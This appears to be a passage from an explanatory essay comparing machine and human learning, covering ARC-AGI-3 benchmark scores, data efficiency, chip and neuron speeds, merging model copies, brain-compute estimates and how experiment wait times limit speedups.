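A player who needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026). The baseline is an upper-median figure from people's play. Levels are weighted 1, 2, 3 and so on, so later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the weights add up to 21, so a player who matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 21, or 29%.

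According to *Schema* (2026), the benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for official tests and 55 private games for a competition. Human testers could solve every game, though not necessarily every tester solved all of them. In March 2026, the best AI systems scored below 1%.

Scores then rose quickly, partly because of changes to the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and manages its memory. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score without new training. One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other compressed a long history so that the model could continue. In one game, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness, while no leading model had got past the first level with the official one.

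The newest verified scores, from 3 September 2026, are for GPT-6 Astra. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects. It scored 99.9% with a Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory.

| Player and set-up | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI systems, March 2026 | Official test | below 1% |
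| GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | Semi-private | 99.9% |
| Competition system with a nine-hour limit | Private | 16.53 |

The last row comes from *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*. Competition systems run under tighter limits on time and equipment, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of a commercial model.

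Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The 62.7% score is better for comparing models, because every developer can use the Standard harness. But the higher score shows that a current model, with suitable software around it, can learn these games from less interaction than people typically need. It does so through in-context learning, without changing its weights.

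This efficiency doesn't take into account the model's computation or earlier training. The Standard test cost about $26,000, or some $470 for each of the 55 games, so the model may have used a great deal of computation to choose each action. Its ability to learn in context came from earlier training on a huge amount of material. People also bring years of experience to the games, but they have heard and read far fewer words than the model was trained on.

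Developers could also have trained a model on many similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that this happened with the two earlier versions of the benchmark, perhaps by accident. When its researchers gave Gemini 3 puzzles written as numbers, the model referred to the correct colours, although they hadn't told it which number stood for which colour. The private sets make it harder to memorise the new games, but practice on similar ones could still help.

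### Do cheap updates lead to wasteful learning?

Most developers have had little reason to make models learn as much as possible from each example. Another pass over old text takes as much computation as one pass over the same amount of new text, and the model usually learns more from new text. As long as there is plenty of new text, training on it is more efficient than repeating the old.

Developers also use extra text to keep their models small. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that a fixed amount of computation gave the best results with about 20 training tokens per weight. Soofi S was trained on about 840 tokens per weight, because a small model that trains for longer is cheaper to run afterwards. The human brain has the opposite balance, with at least 250,000 synapses for every word a person has taken in by age 20.

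The resources needed to change a connection may have influenced how brains and machines learn. When updates use few resources, a training method can work well even if each update helps only slightly. Lasting changes use a lot of a brain's resources, and a brain also gets far less text than a machine, which could have favoured brains that learn more from every experience. This is a hypothesis, and testing it would require learners that differ only in the resources each update uses.

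The weaker claim that gradient descent succeeded partly because it suited existing machines has better support. Olin-Ammentorp uses the term "hardware lottery" for this kind of success. Gradient descent worked well on processors that do many calculations at once, so developers could train on an enormous amount of text within a practical time. This explains why the method spread, but it doesn't show whether another method would need less data on the same hardware.

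Gwern's more specific explanation, which he rates as "unlikely", is that brains may be extremely large networks that make big changes in response to relatively little data. They would perform poorly for a long time and then reach a solution that works well in new situations. He suggests training models with trillions of weights for fewer steps, repeatedly raising the learning rate to a high level. If he is right, such models should do unusually well on difficult examples that fool ordinary networks.

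Some evidence suggests that there is no simple link between how easily a machine can update its connections and how much data it uses. Kim and colleagues reduced the amount of text they needed by using more computation, so easy updates can also help a machine learn more from limited data. Pache and van Rossum review energy-saving methods that raise another problem for the hypothesis. A network that skips examples it already gets right makes fewer changes to its synapses, but it still has to process those examples to determine that it can skip them.

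## Can machine learning outpace human learning?

A model in training takes in text far faster than a person can, but also needs far more of it. Faster circuits, easy copying and bigger computers might make up for that inefficiency, and most arguments that AI will out-learn people rely on at least one of them. But many of these arguments are about how fast a machine can think, and a fast thinker may still learn slowly because it lacks a good method or has to wait for an experiment to finish.

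### Transistors and neurons

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who campaign against the development of superhuman AI, compare switching rates in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A transistor can switch billions of times per second, while an unusually fast neuron fires about a hundred times. Even if a computer needed 1,000 transistor operations to do the work of one spike, they argue, it could run human-quality thought 10,000 times as fast:

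1,000,000,000 / (1,000 × 100) = 10,000

Ege Erdil (2024) objects in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* that switching rates don't show how long useful work takes. His example is NVIDIA's A100, an older relative of the H100. Its clock ticks about once a nanosecond, but it needs about 30 ticks to reach even the nearest cache. To use its circuits efficiently, it needs about 100 microseconds each time it multiplies a layer's inputs by a table of weights. A typical language model has about 100 layers with at least two multiplications each, and each one has to wait for the result of the one before. A token therefore takes

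200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds

At 50 tokens per second, the model generates text about six times as fast as a person reads. The GPU can work on many other requests during the 20 milliseconds each token takes, but this doesn't make any single answer arrive sooner. Specialised chips can generate text faster, though still at far below 10,000 times human speed.

In an online debate about the book's argument, one critic withdrew an objection to the idea that AI would think much faster than people, after another participant argued that biology forces brains to run slowly, while chips have roughly 10,000 times the power density and so a much higher maximum speed. The same participant took the 1,000 operations per spike to be sequential steps, not a count of transistors. A chip can multiply two numbers in about eight clock cycles, although the circuit that does it contains some 20,000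 transistors, so 1,000 cycles allow a lot of arithmetic. Others in the debate still thought that a spike might take far more operations.

The defence describes what chips could do, while Erdil describes what GPUs do now, and closing the gap would be expensive. In a comment on Erdil's post, an engineer who works on AI chips imagines a machine with a separate multiplier for each of a model's 175 billion weights. It would need about 310,000 times as many multipliers as an H100 has, but could run one to two million times as fast as a brain. Erdil doubts it could run that fast, because signals would take too long to cross so much silicon. The engineer doesn't expect anyone to build such a machine, because slower chips that share their circuits between tasks earn more for the same money.

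The speed of machine learning is limited because training updates must run one after another, each starting from the weights that the last one left. If a forward pass takes 20 milliseconds and a backward pass takes twice as long, a million updates take at least 17 hours, however many GPUs the developer uses. The million updates to Soofi S took 50 days. On these assumptions, more GPUs could make such a run about 70 times as fast, but any further speedup would require faster updates or fewer of them.

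The board game Go provides a rough test of whether learning speeds up as much as clock speed does. In *Brain Efficiency*, an essay based on the hardware of 2021, Jacob Cannell estimates that a computer's clock is a million times as fast as a brain's. If learning sped up by the same factor, a program would need five minutes to match the ten years a professional player spends learning. By his estimate, AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, took about 30 hours. It learned roughly 3,000 times as fast as the professional, but took over 300 times as long as those five minutes.

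Cannell's own figures don't support his belief that AlphaZero needed only about 40,000 games, as many as a professional plays in ten years. He counts 100,000 updates with 4,000 positions each, or 400 million positions, a hundred times the 4 million he uses. AlphaGo Zero, a closely related program, played about 5 million games against itself (Carlsmith 2020, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*). So in Go, as with language, the machine learned much faster than a human but needed many more examples.

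### Copies that share what they learn

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton argues that thousands of identical models can each study different data and then pool what they learn by averaging their weight changes. He says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. They do take in that much more text, but it is less clear that they retain that much more. By the earlier estimates, Soofi S can store only two to four times as much information as a person could collect in a century at 10 bits per second.

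In ordinary parallel training, copies of a model pool what they learn exactly. Suppose four copies calculate gradients of 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the same weight, each from an equal share of the text. The average is 5, which is what one computer would get from all the text together. Every copy then makes the same change, so they stay identical. But the copies have to exchange gradients at every update, which is slow if they are in different data centres.

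A method called DiLoCo lets the copies work alone for longer. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, describe it as a repeating round:

1. All copies start from the same shared weights, and each trains on its own text for a set number of updates, such as 30.
2. The computer calculates how far each copy's weights have moved from the shared ones.
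3. It averages these changes and uses the result like a gradient to update the shared weights.
4. Every copy replaces its own weights with the new shared ones.

The copies differ from one another between rounds, so the pooling is no longer exact. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) explains that changing the number of copies now changes the result, unlike in ordinary parallel training. The table shows how much higher or lower the model's prediction error was than after ordinary training on the same total amount of text.

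| Weights in the model | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

More copies make the result worse, but less so in larger models. Charles and colleagues predicted that two copies would do better than ordinary training in models with several billion weights. This held in models with 4 and 10 billion weights, and the two copies needed less than a hundredth of the communication of ordinary training. A single copy trained in the same rounds did better still, so the improvement doesn't come from pooling. Apparently the extra update to the shared weights helps by itself.

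Dividing training among many copies of a model can make the model seriously worse. In *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) divided the training of a model with 512 million weights among up to 96 copies. With 96 copies, the error was 12% higher than in ordinary training when they used the common AdamW method, and 2.1% higher with SPlus, the method that held up best. Even with 64 copies, the AdamW model did no better than one about a third of its size that had trained normally on a third as much text.

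Drift between the copies is only part of the reason. Belilovsky and colleagues also averaged the weights after every update, so the copies had no time to drift apart, and the penalty with 64 AdamW copies was almost as large. Adam's way of scaling gradients explains much of this. Suppose one copy calculates a gradient of 3 for some weight and another calculates −1. The average is 1, so the weight should change. But if each copy first divides its gradient by that gradient's usual size (3 for the first copy and 1 for the second), the results are 1 and −1, which cancel out. SPlus also rescales before averaging, but it spreads the random errors in each copy's changes more evenly, so no direction ends up with a very large error.

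The longer copies train apart, the harder they can be to combine, because different weights can do the same job. The small network from earlier multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. One copy might learn to multiply by 4 with the weights 1 and 4, and another with the weights 4 and 1. Averaging their weights gives 2.5 and 2.5, so the combined network multiplies by 6.25 instead of 4. Copies that start from the same trained model usually stay close enough to avoid this problem. *NoLoCo* (2025) describes runs in which the copies moved apart early in training, while the learning rate was high, and came back together as it fell.

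Hinton's models would train on different data, which makes merging harder if the data cover different subjects. Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, trained copies of one vision model on eight separate tasks, such as recognising road signs and handwritten digits, and then merged them. Between 256 and 2,048 training steps, the copies' average accuracy on their own tasks rose from 88.4% to 90.0%. But with three common merging methods, merging the longer-trained copies produced models about three percentage points less accurate than merging the shorter-trained ones. Seven language tasks gave a similar result. Late in training, the copies were mostly memorising a few difficult examples, and merging destroyed much of what they had memorised.

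Researchers don't agree on when to stop training before a merge. Horoi and colleagues found that plain averaging was the only method that longer training didn't harm, although it gave worse models overall. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026), which covers small language models, reports almost the opposite. Averaging worked best with copies that had trained too little, while methods that discard many of the changes worked best with copies that had trained too long. *Why Do More Experts Fail?* (2025) reports that each extra copy adds less than the last, which limits how many are worth merging.

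Pooling is therefore most reliable when copies exchange their changes often, as GPUs in one data centre do. A million AI assistants that each spent a year in a different job would be much harder to combine by averaging.

### Computing power for thinking and for learning

Cannell argues that brains use energy fairly efficiently, which limits how much faster engineers could make a learner without using more energy. Sending a bit along a wire takes a minimum amount of energy per nanometre, and he estimates that the brain's signals come within about a factor of ten of that minimum. GPUs are within a factor of 10 to 100 of their own limits. A brain-like circuit that uses 10 watts at a thousand cycles per second would use 10 kilowatts at a million and 10 megawatts at a billion. When power is limited, a slow circuit with a large memory works better than a fast circuit with a small one.

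This argument implies a limit on efficiency more than on speed, because a data centre can use far more power than a brain. Cannell himself estimates that 1,000 GPUs could hold a brain-sized network in memory and run 1,000 copies of it at once. He thinks researchers could train these copies in about a month for about $1 million if they understood the rest of how the brain works. At human speed, 1,000 copies would collect a total of 83 years of experience in that month. The estimate therefore seems to depend on the copies combining what they learn with little loss.

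The philosopher Carlsmith estimated how many arithmetic operations per second would be enough to match what a brain can do. One of his methods assumes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, and allows 1 to 100 operations per spike. This gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He thinks that 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹. He calls these figures back-of-the-envelope, and they are for running a mind, not training one. In machine learning, training a model takes far more operations than running it once. One image-recognition network took about 10¹⁹ operations to train but needs about 10¹⁰ to classify a picture.

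We can estimate the computing that goes into a person's learning by multiplying the rate by the length of an upbringing, here thirty years, or about a billion seconds. For the last column of the table, we assume that the work divides perfectly among 10,000 processors, each sustaining the 415 trillion operations per second reached in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*.

| Operations per second in a brain | Total over 30 years | Time on 10,000 processors |
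|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 40 minutes |
| 10¹⁴ | 10²³ | 7 hours |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 3 days |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 9 months |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 7,600 years |

Training Soofi S took about 5 × 10²³ operations, half the total for a human upbringing under Carlsmith's middle estimate. So a publicly funded consortium has already used about as much computing as an upbringing may involve, unless the true figure is near the top of his range.

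The AI researcher Steven Byrnes thinks much less may be enough. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he argues that the requirement is at most 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly what one gaming GPU of that year could do. He gives a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming PC could run an AI with the scientific ability of the mathematician John von Neumann, once people had spent a few years improving the method.

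Byrnes's main reason is that a computer needn't imitate neurons to do what they do. He compares this with software that imitates the Super Nintendo, a games console with a 3-megahertz processor. A program that reproduced the console perfectly needed a PC about 1,000 times as fast, but rougher programs could run the same games on a PC only about eight times as fast. Byrnes thinks, though he gives no calculation, that using the brain's methods without simulating its cells could reduce the computing needed by a factor of about 100.

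According to Byrnes, Cannell objected that a brain's memory wouldn't fit in one GPU, and that compressing it to fit would increase the computing needed. Byrnes had estimated that an adult stores at most about 10 gigabytes, but he later raised this to 100 gigabytes because of people such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. He thinks people's main advantage over models is that they can work out how to do a task they don't already know how to do, not that they store more.

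Byrnes also points out that raising a newborn to become a 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of the engineer's work. For AI, he cites an estimate that the same ratio might be several hundred million. If a machine could learn with the human ratio and 10¹⁴ operations per second, 20 years of learning would take about 6 × 10²² operations, an eighth of what Soofi S used. A thousand gaming GPUs could do that in about nine days, again if the work divided perfectly. Byrnes has no firm explanation for the difference in ratios, but a better learning method is one possibility.

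### Is the learning method the real limit?

If the middle estimates are right, a lack of computing power can't explain why models learn so little from each example. Some sceptics conclude that models need a better learning algorithm, which faster hardware won't provide.

In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), Byrnes assumes, for the sake of argument, that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm fundamentally different from those of today's neural networks, and that nobody yet knows how it works. He is responding to Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress. She thought it unlikely that the amount of computation a human brain does while growing up would be nearly enough to train an AI that transforms the world, partly because several companies could have afforded that much and none had succeeded. If Byrnes's assumption is right, their failure is only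 weak evidence that training such an AI takes more computation, because they didn't know the algorithm they needed to run.

A commenter on Erdil's post makes a similar argument based on how language models behave. Small changes to their design make little difference, so more changes of that kind probably won't improve them much. But the brain uses data better than they do, which suggests that a different approach could produce a large improvement.

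The best reply is that developers don't have to understand a skill to train a system that has it. Carlsmith describes training as turning computing and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to make, and that can include software that learns. GPT-6 Astra's ability to learn the ARC-AGI-3 games quickly, for example, came from a training process that needed a huge number of examples. Months of inefficient training can therefore produce a system that learns efficiently in minutes. The sceptics still have a point about lasting knowledge, because Astra learned the games without changing its weights.

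A new algorithm could also make existing hardware much more useful. Byrnes suggests that after such a discovery, developers might need three to six years to build good tools for it, and might then train a model for less than $10 million. He estimates the training time from AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game *StarCraft II* and took 14 days to train. At the same rate of computing, a model could get through 30 years of human-like learning in 140 days. He calls this only plausible, meaning a chance of more than 25%.

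### Learning that waits for the world

Neither faster chips nor a better algorithm shortens the time that an experiment takes. Suppose an AI system that does research needs ten days for each cycle of learning. It spends eight days on calculation and two days waiting for an experiment. If computing becomes s times as fast, the whole cycle becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/s)

Making computing ten times as fast makes the cycle about 3.6 times as fast, and making it a hundred times as fast makes the cycle 4.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast computing would leave the two days of waiting, so the cycle can never become more than five times as fast. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. If waiting took up 90% of the cycle, faster computing could speed up the cycle by at most about 11%.

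Mathematics and programming involve little of this waiting. Software can check a formal proof or test a program, often within seconds or minutes, and faster computers shorten the check. Learning has to wait longer when the feedback must come from people, as it did for Cursor's coding model Composer in March 2026. Composer's five-hour cycle still allowed its weights to change four or five times a day.

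Laboratory work can be much slower. In their 2026 experiment with sticky tape, Piette and colleagues had to wait at least a day to test a mouse's memory, and a month to show that the memory lasted that long. Composer's cycle could run more than 140 times in that month. An AI might have designed the study or analysed the results in seconds, but it would have had to wait just as long to test the mice.

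Some waiting can happen in parallel. A laboratory with enough space can test 50 mice in the time it takes to test one, and a company can run many robots at once. This produces more data per month, but it doesn't help when the design of one experiment depends on the result of another. If five experiments take a month each and each depends on the one before, they will take five months, however many laboratories are available.

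Robots have a further limit because they have to move real objects. The engineer who imagined a machine a million times as fast as a brain admits that a robot could make little use of that speed. Motors can't move an arm that fast, and a camera needs time to gather light. The engineer expects physical limits to constrain research and development at speed-ups far below a million.

Byrnes considers an extreme version of this problem, in which a model has to control a real robot for tens of thousands of hours and can't share the work among copies. At 20,000 hours, this would take more than two years without a break, however fast the computer was. He thinks it highly unlikely that AI will need so much real-world experience. The model could do most of its learning from videos, books and virtual worlds at computer speed, then practise with real objects at the end. People who have spent their lives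 in the real world soon learn to get around in virtual reality, so he expects learning to carry over in the other direction.

That is a good reply for skills that developers can simulate accurately, but simulation can't replace an experiment meant to discover something unknown. Piette and colleagues had to run an experiment to find out whether mice need cannabinoid receptors to learn from a brief contact with tape, because nobody knew enough to program the answer into a simulation.

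More computing can still help in such fields if it reduces the number of experiments. If a system with infinitely fast computing also chose its experiments so well that it needed only half as many, a project made up of the ten-day cycles described above would be ten times as fast instead of five. But a learner that needed a thousand times as many experiments as a person would still be far slower than the person, however fast it computed. Developers can compensate for inefficient learning from text because they have trillions of words to train on, but adding GPUs doesn't make a month-long experiment finish sooner.
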